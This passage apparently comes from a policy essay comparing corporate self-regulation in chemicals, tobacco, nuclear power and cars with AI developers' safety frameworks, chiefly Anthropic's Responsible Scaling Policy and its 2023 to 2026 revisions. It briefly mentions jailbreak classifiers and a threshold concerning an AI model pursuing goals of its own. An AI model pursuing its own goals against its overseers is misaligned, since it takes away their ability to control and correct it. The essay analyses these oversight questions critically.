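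Tom Ridge, the former homeland security secretary, had called the code a "model program". Congressional investigators visited ten members' plants, all of which reported significant progress, and the improvements at seven included process changes. But the title of another report by the same investigators, which Durbin quoted for its praise of the association, described the extent of chemical plants' preparedness as "unknown".

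Andress described a plant in Baltimore that had passed the code's outside verification. A reporter walked through an unguarded gate there, reached two full railcars of chlorine and left without anyone stopping him. The incident reflected badly on the code, but the plant was also subject to a federal port security law and a city ordinance, so government rules had failed there as well. Andress concluded that guards and gates could not be enough, and that plants should get rid of dangerous chemicals where they could. Cleveland, for example, had converted one of its drinking water plants for about $700,000.

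The two sides nearly agreed on giving companies credit for earlier work. Andress accepted that companies should be able to submit it if the department checked it plant by plant. They still disagreed strongly about safer processes. Durbin argued that removing one danger can create another. For example, a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more truck deliveries, and a less toxic process may run at a higher temperature and pressure. He did not want security officials second-guessing engineers on such choices. Anthropic later raised a similar worry about SB 1047. Andress would have let companies reject alternatives that were impractical, too expensive or no safer, but only if they justified the decision.

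Congress finally acted in October 2006, in a short section of a homeland security spending law. The resulting Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards took effect in June 2007. Companies that held certain chemicals above set amounts had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security, which sorted the high-risk sites into tiers. The companies then had to assess the weaknesses of those sites and submit security plans that met federal performance standards. The department could inspect the sites, fine the companies up to $25,000 a day and, if they still did not comply, shut the sites down.

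This went well beyond the code, because it covered companies outside the association and let officials reject a plan. But the association got most of what Durbin had asked for. The law let the department approve private security programs that met its requirements, and barred it from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular security measure, so it could not require a safer chemical. Congress also exempted water and sewage plants, where operators had shown that switching to safer chemicals was easiest. Congress renewed the program in 2014, then let the department's authority lapse in July 2023.

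## What do tobacco, nuclear power and cars add to the comparison?

Chemical companies carried out at least part of what they advertised as Responsible Care, though outsiders had trouble telling how much. Cigarette companies did worse, promising to look after their customers' health while hiding what they knew about it. American nuclear utilities inspect one another rigorously and keep the results out of their advertising. Carmakers have often used safety to sell cars, but anyone with the money to crash-test a few cars can check their claims.

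### Tobacco

In the early 1950s several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the press reported them. On 4 January 1954 most of the big American cigarette makers responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called their interest in people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and said they did not believe their products were harmful. They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research. John Hill, who ran a public relations company, had convinced the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The plan was to keep the link with disease in doubt by publicising the views of sceptical scientists.

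Eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Teague was summarising other people's work, and some respected scientists still disagreed, so his review does not prove that the executives who signed the statement knew it was wrong. The companies' later statements are harder to defend. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that his company was in the business of selling it. As late as 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a congressional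 committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The tobacco industry announced its advertising code in April 1964, three months after the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. The Federal Trade Commission was then preparing to require health warnings in cigarette advertisements. Companies agreed not to aim advertisements at people under 21, use models who looked younger than 25, or make unsupported health claims. They appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce the code with fines of up to $100,000. It looked tougher than Responsible Care because an outsider could punish members. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packs, but for the next four years it barred federal agencies and the states from requiring one in advertisements. The code may have helped the industry win these terms, though legislators from tobacco-growing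 states had their own reasons to be lenient.

*As Long as It Comes off as a Cigarette Ad* reports that voluntary marketing codes have been largely ineffective, but tobacco companies still promote them in many low- and middle-income countries. In Lebanon in 2000, while the government was considering an advertising ban, industry representatives planned to offer a few marketing concessions and a program against youth smoking. They hoped this would "put the matter to bed" for a long time, as quoted in *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

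According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a planning document written for a large British-based company in 1989 showed that the tobacco industry knew its voluntary agreements did not work. Companies promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. The chemical industry's motives remain unclear, because the timing of its association's security code was consistent with both real concern and a wish to avoid a law.

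From the 1980s, tobacco companies also paid for programs that were supposed to discourage children from smoking. One campaign urged parents to step in, and was introduced in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people. Doctors and legislators endorsed it. But according to *Harmful Marketing*, the companies never meant it to reach parents and used it to reassure politicians that regulation was unnecessary. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris, adds that such programs gave companies a defence in lawsuits and drew money away from campaigns that confronted the industry. The companies' programs either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it.

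Philip Morris ran advertisements with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke" but never evaluated whether they reduced smoking among teenagers. Instead it tracked how often the media mentioned them and how they affected its image, according to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*. In confidential documents quoted in *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns*, the company said the aim of a wider program that began in 1999 was "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris".

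A company's measurements are a good clue to what it wants from a safety program. AI developers do fairly well in this comparison because they test whether their models can help people make weapons and whether their safeguards prevent it.

Most of these accounts come from public health researchers who oppose the industry and choose which documents to quote. But a federal judge who had heard the companies' defence also found against them. The Justice Department sued the industry under an anti-racketeering law in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the companies to admit publicly that they had deceived people about the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes, among other things. The corrections began to appear on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements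 Among US Adults*, after years of appeals and nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

Outside scientists checked early whether cigarettes caused cancer. But they could not check what the companies believed until whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed internal documents, and the first research based on those documents appeared in 1995. By the time the companies lost their credibility, it had helped them sell cigarettes for four decades.

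Unlike cigarette companies, AI developers publicise the dangers of their own product. Anthropic even warned investors about existential risk. But a company can be frank about the dangers of a technology in general and still hide its own lapses, such as a warning from staff that executives ignored. Outsiders would have about as little access to that information as smokers in 1960 had to what cigarette companies knew.

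### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Like chemical companies after Bhopal, they feared that one company's accident could ruin them all. Unlike the chemical association, INPO has continuously included every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

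INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 people, some of them engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch crews handle emergencies in a simulator, observe maintenance and training, and judge whether managers put safety first. They compare what they see with standards that often go beyond the law, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The team then tells the utility's chief executive the result in person. Member utilities must fix the problems the team found, and INPO checks that they have.

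Most of the pressure comes from other chief executives. As of about 2010, INPO's president gathered them in a private room at its yearly conference and revealed every plant's grade. Around 40 percent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. The head of a company whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. This scrutiny seems to make executives better informed about their nuclear plants. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his Cook nuclear station but was less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

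A bad grade also costs money. INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, which charges lower premiums for plants with top ratings. A company that left INPO would have to satisfy the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and might lose its coverage.

INPO's hardest case was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where its inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO sharply criticised the plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988. Utilities learned to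 take INPO seriously, but only after more than three years and a government order. INPO can complain to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership, but it cannot close a reactor.

American plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and they run closer to full capacity. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every utility belongs to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1998 that INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at maximum output (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

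Utilities also have a strong financial reason to cooperate. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Chemical companies were likewise better at preventing accidents, which cost them money, than at cutting pollution, which mostly harmed other people. INPO may work partly because it asks for improvements that tend to save utilities more than they cost.

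### Keeping the grades private

INPO expects its members to keep their ratings confidential and not to use its information for competitive advantage. It also stays out of public and legislative campaigns for nuclear power because these could make it seem less objective. Responsible Care, by contrast, belonged to an association that advertised and lobbied for its members. AI developers are closer to the chemical companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an announcement when they let outside evaluators work inside the company.

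In GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO officials defended keeping INPO's reports secret. They said if the reports were public, employees would be less candid with inspectors, and companies would become defensive to protect their finances and reputations. A utility might then aim only to meet legal requirements, because a report measuring it against a standard of excellence would always contain something embarrassing.

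This is plausible, especially for problems that an inspector can learn about only if somebody mentions them. An operator who has seen a colleague skip a check is more likely to say so if the story won't appear in a newspaper. But nobody has tested the claim by publishing some plants' reports and withholding others', and INPO's members benefit from secrecy whether or not it improves candour. The fact that companies couldn't advertise their ratings may have mattered more than any gain in candour, because it gave them less reason to press inspectors for good ones, although the insurance discount still gives them some.

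The Critical Mass Energy Project sued for copies of INPO reports that the NRC held, and the case went on for years. According to the Department of Justice, a panel of a federal appeals court sent it back for evidence of exactly how disclosure would make the reports worse. In 1992 the same court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had volunteered and would not normally publish, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

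GAO's auditors found that INPO's private warnings sometimes left the public less informed. The NRC normally publishes a notice when a problem at one plant might affect others, and it was issuing about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the utilities. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. A leaking valve of this type could disable a safety system. The NRC dropped the notice after INPO sent its own report to the utilities. People living near the plants did not get the warning, though they could have found much of the underlying information in the utilities' public reports of individual events if they had known to look. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

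In 1982 the NRC also replaced some public oversight with private oversight. It cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work and, in the NRC staff's view, doing it more thoroughly. These were a tiny part of the thousands of inspections the agency carried out each year, and in 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own.

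Outsiders who obtain the private ratings may not be able to interpret them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared some of INPO's evaluations with the government's published assessments of the same plants. The NRC conceded in 1994 that specific findings for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio might appear inconsistent, but argued that the two kinds of report differed in scope and that their overall judgments substantially agreed.

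Eight years later Davis-Besse had the industry's most serious safety problem since Three Mile Island. Leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the NRC had allowed the plant to delay shutting down for an inspection. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, blamed INPO for failing to avert the problem and for its lack of public transparency. The criticism of INPO is fair, but the NRC missed the corrosion too, so the episode is weak evidence that publishing the ratings would have helped.

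INPO does not lobby, but officials now cite the industry's good record as a reason for less regulation. The NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of its planned changes by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Yet several new nuclear companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors, only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

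The newcomers may be right that INPO designed its methods for much larger plants. But INPO has depended on universal membership, insurers who read its reports and a regulator that can shut a plant down. The government would relax its own inspections just as some companies building reactors might stay outside INPO.

### Ford's safety campaign

Ford put safety at the centre of its advertising for its 1956 cars. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, had read Cornell University research on how people were injured in crashes. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a study for the US transport department, the new cars had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact and a mirror with a plastic backing to help keep broken glass from flying out. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to almost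 $22 million and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers photographs comparing crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television.

General Motors' (GM) Chevrolet advertised power and style and outsold Ford. In January 1956 Ford's management told its publicists to play down safety, and by late summer the company's advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

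Ronan disagreed, and the sales figures mostly support him. Ford sold about a quarter fewer cars than in 1955, but so did the industry as a whole, and Ford's share of the market rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Ford also compared the safety options with other features in their first year on sale:

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
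| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | About 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The options differed in price, and Ford supplied the padding and belts at cost, so the comparison overstates demand for them. Another count in Ronan's study puts the figure for belts at 11 percent. Demand was still strong enough to cause a shortage. McNamara told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to provide 1,000 a day. In a Ford survey, 14 percent of buyers called safety their most important reason for choosing the car. The campaign therefore attracted a substantial minority of buyers, but not enough for Ford to outsell a restyled Chevrolet.

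GM had disliked the campaign from the start. Ronan, relying largely on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, reports that GM executives complained to former colleagues who had moved to Ford. They believed that talk of crashes would put people off driving in general. Airlines had similarly already decided not to mention danger in their advertisements. It is uncertain how much this influenced Ford, since the company was also losing to Chevrolet.

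McNamara had argued inside Ford that if carmakers did not act on safety, the government soon would. He too wanted to forestall regulation, but by making cars safer. By late 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association was already calling for federal rules. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and Ronan thought Ford's retreat might have been partly responsible. He also blamed the delay in adopting belts for 200,000 deaths. That estimate is much too high, because it assumes belts would have halved deaths from the first year, when most cars on the road were old and many drivers with belts would not have worn them.

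Outsiders could test the industry's claims even then. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, bought 39 brands of seat belt and tested them with methods devised by a Cornell laboratory. Two-thirds failed, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. Consumers Union didn't need the manufacturers' permission, and buyers could read the results before choosing a belt.

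### Volvo and the crash test

Volvo had more lasting success than Ford in selling safety. In 1959 it introduced the three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap, and let other carmakers use the design. It then built its brand around safety for decades. Its reputation survived even a rigged 1990 American advertisement, in which a truck with giant wheels drove over a row of cars and crushed all of them except the Volvo. The stunt's producers had reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the other cars. After the Texas attorney general took action, Volvo withdrew the advertisement and published corrections, and it and its advertising agency each paid the Federal Trade Commission $150,000. Customers could forgive the deception more easily because they had other evidence that Volvos were safe.

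In the late 1970s, the US government began publishing results from crash tests run at a higher speed than the legally required test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a test in 1995 in which only part of the car's front hits a barrier. It later found that drivers of cars rated good in this test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The institute was assessing its own test, and safer drivers may choose safer cars, but differences between drivers are unlikely to fully explain a gap that large.

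Ratings also put pressure on companies to change their designs. Euro NCAP, a European testing program, published its first results in February 1997. Carmakers complained that the standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection, but Volvo's S40 earned four that July. The Rover 100, a small British car, got one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within the year, though the design was old and near the end of its life anyway.

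Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a harder frontal crash test, in which the barrier hits only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. Many companies strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute could find this because it bought the cars itself and chose how to crash them. It then began rating the passenger's side too. AI developers can likewise design their models for a fixed test.

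Carmakers could not use these ratings as a substitute for regulation, because the legal minimum still applied and outside organizations awarded the stars. They were free to advertise good results, which gave competitors more reason to improve. This is close to the race to the top that Dario Amodei hopes for in AI.

However, people who bought safer cars were also protecting themselves and their families, and progress was slower on protecting people outside the car. Euro NCAP tested from the start how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. Manufacturers improved those scores much less than the scores for people inside the car until 2009, when Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection count towards a car's overall star rating. A published rating of whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon would be more like the pedestrian score, because it would mainly concern harm to people other than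 the buyer.

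## Does promoting a safety program make a company more likely to keep it?

A company that has advertised a safety program for years has an extra reason to follow it, because it has more to lose if people catch it breaking its word. But it also has a reason to promise something easy, judge its own work generously, and change the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Which incentive is stronger depends mostly on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach and how easily the company can rewrite its promise.

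### Reputation as a bond

A company's reputation can work like a bond, which is a sum of money that someone deposits and forfeits if they break an agreement. A developer that promotes its safety framework to customers, recruits and legislators builds trust that brings in revenue, and it loses some of that revenue if they learn that it broke the framework.

A company that cared only about money would keep a promise when:

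yearly cost of keeping it < chance of detection × revenue lost if detected

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any new model until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards, and the delays cost it $100 million a year. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Revenue lost if detected | Expected loss from a breach | Cheapest choice |
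|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known promise | 50% | $150 million | $75 million | Break it |
| Heavily promoted promise | 50% | $400 million | $200 million | Keep it |
| Heavily promoted but hard to check | 20% | $400 million | $80 million | Break it |
| Heavily promoted but easy to rewrite | 50% | $400 million | $200 million | Rewrite it, at a cost of $60 million |

Promotion raises the revenue at stake from $150 million to $400 million, so a breach that would have saved the company money now costs it more than keeping the promise. A breach would still save money on average if outsiders would detect only one in five. The company could also save money by announcing a new policy and explaining its reasons. Everyone would then know about the change, but the company would lose only $60 million because customers forgive an open revision more readily than a secret breach.

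Companies may also keep a safety promise for reasons other than money. Executives may believe in it, and employees who joined because of it can make breaking it very unpleasant. Keeping the promise also gets more expensive as a company grows, because delaying a model costs far more when each release earns billions than when the company has few customers. A successful brand can therefore raise both the cost of breaking the promise and the cost of keeping it.

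### What happens inside the company

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a public promise affects the people who have to keep it. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the rewrite of its policy that took effect in February 2026.

Karnofsky credits the old RSP with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's staff had to build classifiers into its products, make them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get the companies that resell Claude to use the classifiers too. Many of the staff were busy with other work and had their own views about what was dangerous. He thinks the work succeeded because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported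 it. Staff also hesitated to loosen a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

On this account, the bond worked mainly through pressure inside Anthropic, with little from customers. Karnofsky conceded that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training, but he still thought the incentive was strong. He had reason to emphasise this pressure, because he was defending a new policy that relies on it.

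He was less happy with the RSP's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its computers, and he worried that this focus had led the company to neglect duller work that would protect it against more kinds of attack.

The promise also put pressure on Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the RSP would have required it to slow down or stop unilaterally, which Karnofsky wrote could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but an outsider would struggle to check this.

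Anthropic faced such a decision on 10 February 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A model that could do so would have crossed a threshold that required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and, as GovAI noted, no longer committed to providing that explanation.

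Promotion can also encourage vague promises. A promise of "ongoing reduction" in waste, like the one in Responsible Care, looks nearly as good in an advertisement as a promise to cut waste by 30 percent, and is much harder to break. Companies do not have to respond to this incentive. Anthropic's first RSP was fairly precise, but that precision made the company's later retreat easier to see.

### Improving in order to avoid a law

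A company may also make improvements voluntarily to keep legislators from acting. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, polluting companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. People who would like a stricter law then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for it. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law should be.

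Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost the public $30 million, for a net gain of $70 million. If the companies volunteer improvements worth $71 million, the public is better off not campaigning. The companies avoid both the stricter law and the cost of fighting it. Both sides can end up better off than after a political battle, even though the air is dirtier than it would have been under the law.

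If campaigning cost $90 million instead, the companies would have to volunteer only slightly more than $10 million of improvements. The model therefore predicts that companies will do more when people can organise easily. Maxwell and his co-authors found some support for this in American data, which showed that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members.

This bargain benefits the public only if people know what they are getting and the companies can't withdraw it. If the program in the example is really worth only $20 million, people have given up a net gain of $70 million for it. They also lose if the companies deliver the full improvement for two years and then cut back, because another campaign would cost money and political support may have faded. AI frameworks are vulnerable to both problems, since outsiders can't easily check them and developers can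 amend them.

Voluntary programs can also make legislation easier, an effect the model leaves out. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that such policies help by informing officials about what companies already do. Karnofsky had hoped the policies would give regulators a minimum standard if politicians wanted to act, and would be the best available protection if politicians did not. In his experience, policymakers are much more willing to require a safeguard that companies already use than one that nobody has tried.

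California's SB 53 supports this view, because it required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks after several had written them voluntarily. But the law did not include the most demanding promise in Anthropic's framework, which was to pause in defined circumstances, and Karnofsky conceded that no government had come close to requiring this.

A company can also try to forestall stricter rules by proposing a law of its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Under the model, the public should compare such a bill with the laws states would otherwise have, including those they have not yet written.

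### How the promise to stop changed

In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could make them safe. The announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, also promoted this rule as an incentive to solve safety problems, because doing so would "unlock further scaling".

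Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop or delay | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
| If competitors are reckless | Still no excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning |
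| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances so that the company can afford one | No such commitment |
| What Anthropic will do regardless of others | Follow the whole policy | Keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish regular Risk Reports and set public safety goals |
| Security against hackers backed by powerful states | Sketched tentatively for models two levels above those of the time | Recommended to the industry |

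Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own safeguards are adequate and Anthropic cannot match those safeguards. Neither rule covers a close race between companies with poor safeguards, which is probably the most worrying situation.

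Anthropic had been moving in this direction for some time. In a footnote to the first version, it rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable. The only exception it foresaw was something like a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it allowed itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

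In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to work out tests for the next level of danger before its models reached the current one. Anthropic said in the changelog in later copies of its safety policy that the promise added needless complexity because thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. In the summary on its website, the company called the changes minor and mentioned only the looser commitment that replaced the promise.

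On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated employees. It switched on the level 3 safeguards later that month. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger those safeguards. Anthropic's explanation was reasonable. It was mainly worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But Karnofsky later wrote that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic changed the requirement shortly before it would have had to meet it.

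### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

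Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would alarm governments and other developers into acting. According to Anthropic, this failed partly because nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

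A single company may also be unable to put some safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. If so, it rejected a way of avoiding its commitments that would have drawn less attention.

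GovAI's analysts first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy, but came to think that admitting the problem openly was better than the two alternatives they considered. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind, or kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger. The analysts had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

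### What the critics objected to

Many critics did not want Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and agreed that the company should abandon it. But he complained that Anthropic had gained a great deal from a promise it then broke, and said that people should hold it accountable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

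Habryka wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. Some had said the company would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He also pointed to an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for doubting that the RSP set clear conditions for pausing. Hubinger replied that he had said only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that someone who can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything.

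Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true but had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a reader of the bold text about pausing could easily have thought that revisions would change only the details.

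Karnofsky also argued that people were punishing revisions too harshly. He said that if he had known any loosening would look dishonourable, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy from the start. Treating promises as bonds can therefore discourage them, since careful companies will promise very little if they lose heavily whenever they correct a mistake. Anthropic could have avoided much of the problem by describing the pause as an experiment, though the pause would then have been less useful for attracting staff and persuading legislators.

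A company that rewrites one promise is also trusted less when it makes the next. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalled that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the most advanced AI, and that when it did, they pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy instead. People like Bloom will now trust a new commitment from Anthropic less, so the company will have less to lose by breaking it.

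### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it; clarifies the threshold for automating AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
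| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the research threshold; limits who must see full Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version |

Version 3.2 strengthened the policy, because the executives who decide whether to release a model no longer have sole control over who reviews their reasoning. Version 3.3 is harder to judge because it lowered the scale of disaster that counts, from one far worse than COVID-19 to one at least comparable, but also narrowed which models cross the threshold. A model now crosses it only if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit.

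Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework weakened one internal check. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and noted that they could object if the public version left out too much. It now has to show them to only 200 or more people, about 4 percent of a workforce of 5,000, while the others see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This may be true, but fewer employees can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

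The same version also clarified that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. This change fits Anthropic's aim of using the threshold to detect runaway progress. But a company that keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it will have trouble convincing outsiders that it isn't changing the definition to accommodate the models.

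Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. In August it published a long *Risk Report* (2026), with a section on how the RSP had changed since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met one of its public goals almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic assessed the result itself. It also chose its goals partly because they were achievable, and describes them as "not hard commitments", so meeting one is weaker evidence of restraint than an expensive pause would be.

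Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP in November 2026, just before its shares began trading. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

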